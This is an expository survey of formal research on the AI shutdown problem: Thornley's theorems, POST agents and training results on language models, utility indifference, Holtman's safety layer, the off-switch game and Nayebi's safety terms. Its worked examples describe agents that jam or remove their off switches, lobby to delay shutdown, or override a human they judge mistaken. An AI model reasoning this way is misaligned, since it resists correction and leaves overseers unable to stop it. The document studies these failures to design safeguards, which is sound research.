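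For example, suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that an idle day before shutdown makes no difference to it. It then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down tomorrow. To prevent the shutdown, it will use all the resources it could have used to find those 50 facts. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

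Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem leaves out what an agent learns when people ask it to stop. Suppose the drone values flying on at 10 and shutting down at 0. The dispatcher asks it to shut down, and the drone infers that flying on carries a 50% chance of a collision worth −40. Flying on is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−40) = −15, so the drone prefers to shut down. Thorstad adds that an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had tampered with the switch after such a request, so it would violate the third condition.

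Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be confident that the training had worked. A drone trained not to jam the signal might learn to dislike only jamming. It could still build a decoy switch or talk the dispatcher out of using the real one.

Thorstad is right that the theorem does not show that agents in general will resist a request to stop. But his reply assumes that the drone's utility function gives weight to collisions or to the dispatcher's wishes. If it gives weight only to deliveries, the drone learns from the request only that its deliveries may be about to end, and it still has a reason to jam the signal. An off switch is partly a safeguard against designers giving the drone the wrong goal, so a safety proof has to cover this drone too.

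### Giving up completeness

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that the theorems do not apply to them. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a history that ends when the agent shuts down. A POST drone prefers five deliveries by noon to four by noon, but has no preference between five by noon and any number by evening. This gap makes its preferences incomplete. When it has to choose between trajectories of different lengths, it chooses at random.

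Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. Suppose options $X$ and $Y$ both give some probability to each length in the same finite set $L$, and to no others. The agent chooses $X$ over $Y$ whenever

$$\sum_{\ell\in L}u(X\mid \ell)\;>\;\sum_{\ell\in L}u(Y\mid \ell)$$

where $u(X\mid\ell)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $\ell$. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

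Suppose the drone has an even chance of shutting down at noon or in the evening. It can make 4 deliveries by noon or 10 by evening. Jamming the signal takes as long as one delivery, so the drone would make only 3 or 9, but it raises the chance of lasting until evening to 90%. An agent that maximises the expected number of deliveries jams the signal, because it expects 8.4 deliveries (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9) if it jams and 7 (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10) if it doesn't. A drone that follows Neutrality+ compares 3 + 9 = 12 with 4 + 10 = 14 and leaves the signal alone.

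If jamming used no resources, both sums would be 14 and the rule wouldn't favor either option. POST also doesn't guarantee the fourth of the five conditions. In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a supporter of the proposal concedes that a POST agent would build sub-agents if doing so looked worthwhile for each length of run. The supporter expects exact copies to be as neutral as the original, and expects people to notice other sub-agents because a POST agent wouldn't spend resources to hide them.

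To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays many rounds on the same grid but has no memory of earlier rounds. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

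$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $a$ is how many earlier rounds had the length the agent has now chosen, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose a short run in each of the first two rounds. In the third, a perfect short run earns 0.9 and a perfect long run earns 0.9<sup>−1</sup>, or about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember what it chose before, the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises this reward over several rounds chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as it can in each.

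Their first experiments used very simple agents on a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. They also measured usefulness, the share of available coins the agent collects given the length it chose. With two standard training algorithms, neutrality was 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0 for agents trained with ordinary rewards. Usefulness was 0.74 for both, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random keeps agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

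They also trained language models to behave this way. In an early test with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the training cut the rate at which the model chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%. A revised version from June 2026 used two larger models and a test closer to the jamming example. On each of 500 prompts, the model could make it more likely that shutdown came later. Doing so always raised its expected score but lowered its score for each length of run.

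| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Prompts on which this was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

The training prompts had no such gambles, so the models were applying what they had learned to a new kind of choice. But an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would never choose to influence shutdown on these prompts, and these models still gave that choice a probability of at least 0.23. In a control test, the trained Llama model tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for every length, so it seems to have learned something cruder than the rule in the theorem.

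Thorstad's other complaint is that neutral agents perform badly. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, but its usefulness score is still perfect because it collects every coin available in each run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley argues that agents that follow Neutrality+ can still be useful in the ordinary sense, because they behave like ordinary agents that are certain they can't affect when they shut down. No experiment has tested this yet. Some loss of usefulness seems unavoidable, since people sometimes want an agent to keep itself running. For example, a neutral drone wouldn't spend time on a repair whose only benefit was to stop inspectors from grounding it.

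### Compensating the agent for shutdown

An older proposal keeps the utility function and adjusts what the agent receives. Holtman illustrates the problem it addresses with an agent that runs a factory and can make ten cars at each step. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always earns 1. The agent can also make nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

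The agent earns 20 points a step from petrol cars before the press and 10 from electric cars afterwards. It gives up only 2 points to lobby, so lobbying is worthwhile if it delays the press by a whole step. In Holtman's simulations, when each round of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, the agent kept lobbying and the press never came. If each electric car earns 2 points after the press, the agent makes 20 points a step either way and doesn't lobby at all. If each earns 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier press.

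It would be hard to get this balance exactly right in advance. If people set the number when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby about the number instead. Armstrong's solution, which he called utility indifference (2010), is for the agent to calculate its own compensation. If someone presses the button, it receives $U_S$ plus

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press}]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press}].$$

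Its expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button. If a drone gets 10 units of utility from continuing to fly and 0 from shutting down, it receives 10 extra units for shutting down. Thornley notes that agents of this kind violate Option Set Independence, so his theorems don't apply to them.

But such an agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists what can go wrong. The agent has no reason to maintain equipment that it needs only for shutting down, to keep the person with the button informed, or to avoid building helpers that ignore shutdown orders. Suppose a drone could make 0.1 more deliveries on average by removing the receiver for its off switch, because it would weigh less. If nobody presses the switch, the drone gains 0.1. If somebody does, its compensation rises by 0.1 and also makes up for any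 penalty for failing to stop. So the drone removes the receiver. It had no incentive to influence whether the dispatcher pressed the switch, but now it won't stop if the dispatcher does.

Causal indifference, a variant proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, fixes some of this. The agent scores each plan in two imagined cases and adds the scores. In the first case, the order to stop arrives whatever the agent does, and in the second it never arrives. The drone keeps its receiver because it needs the receiver in the first case, and it avoids building disobedient helpers for the same reason. But it still has no reason to make sure the dispatcher knows what is going on.

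### What Holtman's safety layer proves

Holtman develops Armstrong's idea into a safety layer, a change to the reward function that designers can apply to any utility-maximising agent, however capable. The layer balances the rewards before and after a press and gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's main parts. He proves that an agent with this layer satisfies all five conditions, including the one about successors that earlier designs failed, and a sixth that he adds.

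The proof covers what Holtman calls "non-hostile universes". A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the agent's safety features, such as an attacker who rewires the drone. The proof also doesn't show that the agent is safe before anyone presses the button. Holtman warns that people may not survive the discovery of a loophole in the agent's original utility function, so he recommends making that function as safe as possible too.

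Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raised with Holtman the more general objection that even if an agent provably has a formal property, that property may not be corrigibility. An example comes from Holtman himself, who reports that a later paper of his describes an agent that satisfies all the conditions but is still less corrigible than people would like.

The 2015 paper also helps explain the gap, because it gives both an informal description of corrigibility and five formal conditions on the utility function. The informal description rules out manipulating or deceiving the programmers, while the formal conditions rule out only manipulation that affects the button or the agent's successors. Holtman can therefore claim to meet all five conditions, while Carey and Everitt, who count his work among the indifference methods, write that no algorithm so far meets all the informal criteria.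 These claims can both be true, so what it means for an agent to be "provably corrigible" depends on which definition the proof used.

### When shutdown leaves people better off

Carey and Everitt start from the outcome instead. They call an agent's policy beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least 0, where 0 is whatever level counts as neutral. They then prove that three conditions are enough:

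- Obedience: the agent, along with any sub-agents, is certain to shut down if the human asks.
- Vigilance: the human asks whenever, given what they know, shutting down would be better than letting the agent continue. They may also ask at other times.
- Caution: shutting the agent down every time would give the human an expected utility of at least 0.

The proof takes each situation the human might observe. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does so, and the human gets the value of stopping. Otherwise continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the human gets at least the value of stopping whether they ask or not. Write $U$ for the human's utility, $U_{\text{stop}}$ for what it would be if the agent shut down, and $P(o)$ for the probability of observing $o$. Averaging over the situations gives

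$$\mathbb{E}[U]=\sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid o]\;\ge\;\sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{stop}}\mid o]=\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{stop}}]\;\ge\;0$$

where the last step is caution.

Suppose a drone proposes to drop a parcel. Half the time there is a driveway below and the drop is worth +4, and half the time there is a road and it is worth −10. Stopping is normally worth 0. The table shows what happens if one condition fails.

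| Case | Driveway | Road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| No obedience: the drone ignores the order to stop | 4 | −10 | −3 |
| No vigilance: the dispatcher approves everything | 4 | −10 | −3 |
| No caution: stopping above a road is worth −6 | 4 | −6 | −1 |

In the last case, the dispatcher is right to stop the drone above a road, because −6 is better than −10, but people are still worse off on average. Caution is meant to prevent an agent from making itself so hard to replace that stopping it would do too much harm.

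Obedience is the only one of the three conditions that doesn't depend on what is good for the human. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that chooses the best policy satisfying all three, but a designer would need the human's true utility function to apply it directly. They point out that a designer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it instead. The conditions also permit some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, if the overall result was good enough.

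The case without vigilance shows that deference doesn't guarantee benefit. That drone always waits for approval and obeys whatever the dispatcher decides. A designer could correctly prove that it always defers, as some of Aran Nayebi's theorems do for other agents, but the drone would still produce 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3 on average.

An AI that benefits people doesn't necessarily defer to them either. A drone that ignores the dispatcher but recognises every road produces an average of 2, the same as the obedient drone with a vigilant dispatcher. Carey and Everitt similarly describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and disobeys the resulting instruction, but works out what the user really wants and shuts down when it should. If the user came to want only obedience, the same chatbot would give them an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

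Turner had suggested that this kind of change is a reason to want corrigibility, because people should be able to change their minds without the agent leaving them worse off than if it had shut down. Carey and Everitt consider every change of mind that leaves the human as vigilant as before. They prove that a policy meets Turner's condition for all of these changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

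## How uncertainty about human wishes can make deference optimal

A designer can make an agent obey by adding a rule or a reward for obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used neither in the off-switch game, where the delivery drone asked the dispatcher because its goal was to do whatever the dispatcher wanted and it wasn't sure what that was. The general proof is a few lines long, and most later work on the game is about what happens when one of its assumptions fails.

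### The proof

Let $U$ be the value to the human of the act the agent has in mind, on a scale where switching off is worth 0. The agent doesn't know $U$, but it has a probability for each value that $U$ might take. The proof works out what each option is worth, and every step needs an assumption:

1. The agent's payoff is the human's utility, and the agent maximises its average. Acting at once is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and switching off is worth 0.
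2. The human knows $U$ and approves the act exactly when $U$ is zero or more, and the agent knows this. If the agent waits, the human lets every good act through and stops every bad one.
3. The human's answer takes effect. A refusal yields 0, because the agent doesn't go ahead anyway.
4. Asking is free, and there is only one act to decide on. An approved act is still worth $U$, and an agent that is off misses nothing later.

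Waiting therefore yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. This is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

and waiting is at least as good as either alternative. If the agent thinks $U$ might be negative, waiting is strictly better than acting, because it avoids some losses. If the agent thinks $U$ might be positive, waiting is strictly better than switching off.

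Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a human who will block the act if it is harmful has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the value of information, which is how much the agent expects to gain by letting the choice depend on what the human knows.

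### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting yields 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p. This is more than the 2 expected from acting immediately only when $p$ is below 0.4, so above that the agent acts without asking.

If the agent has confidence $q$ (more than a half) that the act is good, acting is worth 20q − 10 and waiting is worth 10q − 10p, where $p$ is the human's chance of being wrong. Waiting is better when $p$ is less than 1 − q, which is the agent's own chance of being wrong. So when the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent defers only if it thinks the human is less likely than the agent itself to be wrong.

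| Agent's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Agent defers if the human's error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10p | below 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10p | below 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10p | below 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10p | zero, and then it is indifferent |

An agent that is certain an act is worth +10 will disable its off switch if there is any chance that the human will press it by mistake. If the act is really worth −10, the agent does it anyway, because it treats any objection as human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the act's value $U$, waiting is optimal for an agent that is certain of $U$ only if the human is rational.

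An AI is sometimes right to ignore a human. For example, if a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

They also derive a formula for an agent whose probabilities for $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

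where $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the human approves an act worth $U$, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that chance rises with $U$, and $P(C)$ is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if something random, such as lightning, overruled it equally often. The first term is what it gains because the human's answers depend on $U$. As the agent becomes certain, $\sigma$ shrinks to 0 and only the loss remains.

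A designer can't fix this by making the agent's uncertainty, $\sigma$, as large as possible. In the paper's simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An agent that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to ask but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell-curve assumption. They describe the agent's choice with five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. This lets them treat refusing a good act and approving a bad one separately. In the example above, if the dispatcher refuses every bad act, the agent stops asking once the dispatcher also refuses more than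 two thirds of the good ones. If the dispatcher instead approves every good act and some bad ones, waiting is never worth less than 2, so the agent never gains by going ahead alone.

The printed statements of the main theorem and its corollary contain slips, so anyone using these results should work from the theorem's proof, which gives 6 − 10p for the example. Read literally, the corollary implies that no agent ever strictly prefers to act without asking. The five numbers are enough only if the human's error rate doesn't depend on the stakes. If good acts are equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the human refuses half of those worth 1 and none of those worth 19, the formula gives an average loss of 2.5 per good act, but the actual average is 0.25.

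Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken human as someone trying to minimise their own utility. With only two possible answers, this makes no difference to the arithmetic. They also object, more fairly, that the agent in that model never learns anyone's preferences. In their own version, the human first makes a series of choices, and the agent uses them to estimate the human's utility function before the game begins. They prove that if the human sometimes errs, the agent will stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about that function. A reward model that gives each answer a single score doesn't represent that uncertainty.

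They also show that the usual way of collecting preferences can weaken deference. People who compare answers for a language model usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable. Someone may then choose one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the agent will conclude that the person is unreliable.

### An agent whose beliefs are wrong

The agent compares its own doubt with the human's error rate, and it may be wrong about either. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what a programming error can do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a human knows the goal and a machine has to infer it.)

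In Carey's game, the agent chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it thinks the risky act is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it chooses the risky act whatever the human says. In 5% of games the faulty agent causes a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. No game can earn more than 2, so the overall average is negative whatever the human does.

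An off switch alone doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to gain by ignoring it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can recommend the safe act and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if there is a route on which nobody can switch the agent off, the faulty agent takes it and the average is negative again.

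The theorem doesn't cover the faulty agent, which is certain the risky act is good and believes the human sometimes makes mistakes. Carey notes that a wrong prior (the probabilities the agent starts with) can do the same damage as a wrong reward function.

Leaving something out of the agent's model has a similar effect. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is too disobedient if its model lacks features that the human cares about, and more obedient if the model has extra, irrelevant ones. They therefore suggest erring towards a more complex model. They also propose that the robot obey for a trial period and keep obeying if its model predicts the human's orders badly. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the trial, and then always performs the bad action,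 so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good one.

Even an agent with the right list of possible goals can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The robot has to infer the shape from where the person puts each block. At one point shape A needs a block at the side, while for shape B a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The usual kind of robot assumes that people build as if they were alone, so it expects a side block with probability 1 for A and ½ for B. If it began with probability $b$ for A, then after seeing a side block its probability for A is

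$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for A, this raises it to 0.4, so the robot still thinks B is more likely and builds it. A block on top would have made it more confident in B. Whenever the robot starts with a probability below one third for A, a person who wants A cannot stop it from building B. The robot can avoid this problem by assuming that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make this clear, so the robot can infer from a block on the side that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of such reasoning gives the person and the robot an optimal joint strategy.

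### An agent that knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything about the act that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In one of its games, an assistant writes code to delete files from a computer. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

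| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to answer without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so the human approves. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Always asking is therefore a mistake here, even though the human is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what the human wants.

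If the assistant can first tell the human which type of code it has, the human can refuse both bad combinations, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. But if it can share only part of this information, letting it share more can make it defer less.

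Telling the human more can also reduce deference. In a second game there are three equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. The human approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, always asking would yield 7/6, but the assistant can get 4/3 by running type A code without asking and asking only about type B. The difference between 7/6 and 4/3 comes from type A code on version 1.0, which is worth +1 but which the human would refuse for fear of the −5 from type B.

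In these games, the assistant avoids asking the human only when not asking raises the human's average payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that avoiding asking is still a concern if the payoffs leave out some of what the human cares about.

### Asking more than once

The original game also has only one round, and asking the human has no downside. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines both assumptions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a game of 100 rounds in which the agent proposes an act and the human orders it to shut down. The agent infers that the act was bad. But it has 99 rounds left and other acts to propose, so it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes another act in the next round. They fix this problem by letting the human answer "wait", which rejects a proposal without ending the game. The agent can then infer from a shutdown order that it has nothing worthwhile left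 to propose.

The downside of asking matters most for confident agents. In the example with equal stakes and a faultless human, an agent that is 60% confident will ask as long as the downside is less than 4 units of utility. At 99% confidence, it will ask only if the downside is less than 0.1. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that would be safe but nearly useless because it checks with its owner before picking up each mug.

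The agent also has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose it is 60% confident that an act is good, and the human errs 10% of the time. If the human approves the act once, Bayes's rule raises the agent's confidence to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. The remaining 7% doubt is less than the human's error rate, so the agent takes the same act next time without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the agent can learn about $U$ only from the human. An agent with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

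### Neth's two objections

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent may not value learning and may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

The argument about learning starts from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes's rule. Neth doubts that AI agents will meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an agent that knows its updating might go wrong can have good reason to turn down free information.

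The objection about learning doesn't affect the proof above, which never uses Good's theorem. If the human's answer takes effect automatically, the agent doesn't have to update on it. With a human who never errs, waiting is at least as good as acting for every value of $U$, so an agent that chooses by the worst case also has reason to wait. Neth notes in a footnote that the objection applies when the agent hears the answer and then makes its own decision. Many real agents work this way, because they receive a refusal as just another input. Anyone who relies on the proof therefore has to show separately that a refusal stops the agent.

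Neth's argument about misleading answers is stronger. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so it is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she isn't honest with herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. This is less than 40 when ε is above about 1.2%, so Rob then books without asking.

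The arithmetic is right, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the human answers correctly. Neth also uses the example to distinguish deferring from learning, since Rob may be willing to listen to Alice without letting her decide. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, while hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer.

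Neth concludes that the off-switch game doesn't solve its intended problem. The game was appealing because designers who couldn't write down the right reward function could rely on the agent's uncertainty instead. If people sometimes give misleading answers, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to get right as the reward function.

### How much of the result survives

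The best defence of ignoring the human is that an agent with accurate beliefs does so only when the human can expect to benefit. If people in the example really err more than 40% of the time, they are better off with an agent that acts alone. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post similarly argues that human mistakes do little harm if the agent knows exactly what kind of mistakes people make.

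Neth accepts this reasoning for an agent with a reasonable prior, so the dispute is about how accurate the prior has to be, and it needn't be exact. When the stakes are equal, an agent that remains at least 10% doubtful will defer to any human it believes to be wrong less than 10% of the time. Giving an agent that much doubt is much easier than writing down everything people want, although the agent has to remain doubtful as it learns.

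An agent is also more willing to defer when it recognises that acting could be disastrous. Suppose it is 99% sure that an act is worth +10, but sees a 1% chance that the act is worth −1,000. Acting has an expected value of −0.1, while waiting for a human who is wrong with probability p has an expected value of 9.9 − 19.9p, so the agent will wait even if the human is wrong almost half the time. If the bad case were worth −10, the agent would wait only if the human were wrong less than 1% of the time. Neth's example of an AI that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange is therefore worrying mainly if the AI gives almost no probability to people minding.

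The theorem can't protect against that mistake, or against Carey's sign error. Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small enough to verify and can override the rest of the agent even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could be built within the CIRL framework, but doesn't construct one.

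## Giving safety terms more weight than the task

Carey's remedy for an agent with wrong beliefs was a small module that could override the rest of the program. A designer can try for a similar effect inside the utility function by assigning so much utility to waiting for approval that no task could be worth more.

The drone that lost 0.01 for harming a bystander still removed them when the delivery was in doubt, because the penalty was too small. To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed the most utility the task could ever provide, so that amount must be bounded. The bound lets the designer work out how large a penalty is enough, although a bound on a utility function restricts nothing by itself.

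*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this idea to the off-switch game. The abstract of the revised version calls the result "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility" in that game.

### Five terms and three conditions

In Nayebi's version of the game, the agent and the human may see different things, as in the file-deletion game. The agent can send the human a message. It then acts without approval, waits for the human's answer, or switches itself off. Its utility function is a weighted sum of five terms:

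$$U_A=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5$$

1. Deference ($U_1$) is 1 if the agent waits, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. Switch access ($U_2$) compares the chance that the off switch works after the agent's move with the chance if the agent had done nothing. It is minus the size of the difference.
3. Truthfulness ($U_3$) is 1 if every sentence the agent sends is true, and −1 otherwise.
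4. Low impact ($U_4$) depends on some auxiliary utilities that the designer picks, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the power supply still works. It is minus the average amount by which the agent's move changes them, again compared with doing nothing.
5. Task usefulness ($U_5$) is the value of the outcome to the human, and lies between −B and B.

The weights get smaller down the list, and they must satisfy three conditions:

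$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is the value of $U_4$ for the smallest impact that registers. Suppose $B$ is 1, $c_{\min}$ is −0.5, and the weights are 20, 9, 8, 6 and 1. The conditions then require 20 > 12, 8 > 4 and 6 > 4, so these weights satisfy them. The second weight appears in none of the conditions because Nayebi assumes that waiting never disables the switch.

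The first term rewards the agent for waiting. In the original off-switch game, the agent waited because the human knew something useful. Here the designer writes the desired behaviour into the objective, and the theorem is meant to show that the other terms can never outweigh the first.

### The proof for a single round

The proof compares the worst that can happen to an agent that behaves well with the best that can happen to one that doesn't. With the weights above, the totals are:

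| What the agent should do | Worst total if it does | Best total if it doesn't | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 20 − 8 − 6 − 1 = 5 | −20 + 8 + 1 = −11 | 16 |
| Tell the truth while waiting | 20 + 8 − 6 − 1 = 21 | 20 − 8 + 1 = 13 | 8 |
| Avoid impact while waiting and telling the truth | 20 + 8 − 1 = 27 | 20 + 8 − 3 + 1 = 26 | 1 |

For any weights, the three margins are

$$\Delta_1=2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\quad \Delta_2=2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\quad \Delta_3=|c_{\min}|\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$$

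and the three conditions on the weights are the same as requiring each margin to be positive. Nayebi concludes that an optimal agent always waits, sends only true messages and has no impact on the auxiliary utilities. It uses whatever freedom remains to do its task as well as it can.

The argument for waiting is sound, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about the human. A drone with these terms waits even for a dispatcher who decides by tossing a coin, whereas the drone in the original game dropped the parcel at once. It also waits if the task term has a sign error, as long as the faulty values stay between −B and B. Designers no longer need to give the agent the right amount of doubt about what people want.

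But an agent with Nayebi's terms may leave people worse off because it always asks, even in cases like the file-deletion game, where an assistant that couldn't describe its code did better for the human by sometimes acting without asking. Nayebi does prove that the agent benefits the human on average if the human is vigilant and shutting down is acceptable, the same conditions that Carey and Everitt used.

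### When the agent cannot be sure

The argument for truthfulness has a gap. In the proof, Nayebi replaces every false sentence with a true one and shows that the total goes up. But a sentence counts as false if it doesn't match the hidden state of the world, and the agent chooses its words knowing only what it has observed. If it isn't sure which of its sentences are false, it can't make the replacement.

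Suppose a drone is 99% sure there is a driveway below. The dispatcher approves the drop if the drone says flatly that there is one, and refuses if it only reports what its camera shows. A drop is worth 1 on a driveway and −1 on a road, and a refusal is worth 0. The camera report is certainly true, so it scores 8 for truthfulness and 0 for the task. The flat statement scores, on average, 8 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 7.84 for truthfulness and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for the task, or 8.82 in total. The drone therefore makes the flat statement, which is false one time in a hundred, even though the weights satisfy all three conditions.

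With these weights, the drone will accept up to a one-in-eight chance of making a false statement if it gains enough on the task. A larger weight on truthfulness lowers that limit but never to zero, just as no finite weight on injuries kept the earlier drone on the ground. The weights give a term strict priority only if the agent's own choice determines whether it satisfies the term. Waiting meets this condition because the agent always knows whether it is waiting.

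The low-impact term raises a different problem, choosing the auxiliary utilities. Suppose there are two, and one is whether the drone still has its parcel. An approved delivery changes the average by 0.5 and loses the drone 3 points, but the task term can add back at most 2. The drone therefore scores higher if the dispatcher refuses, so it picks the true statements most likely to get a refusal. The third condition on the weights guarantees this result whenever a successful delivery counts as an impact and a refusal doesn't.

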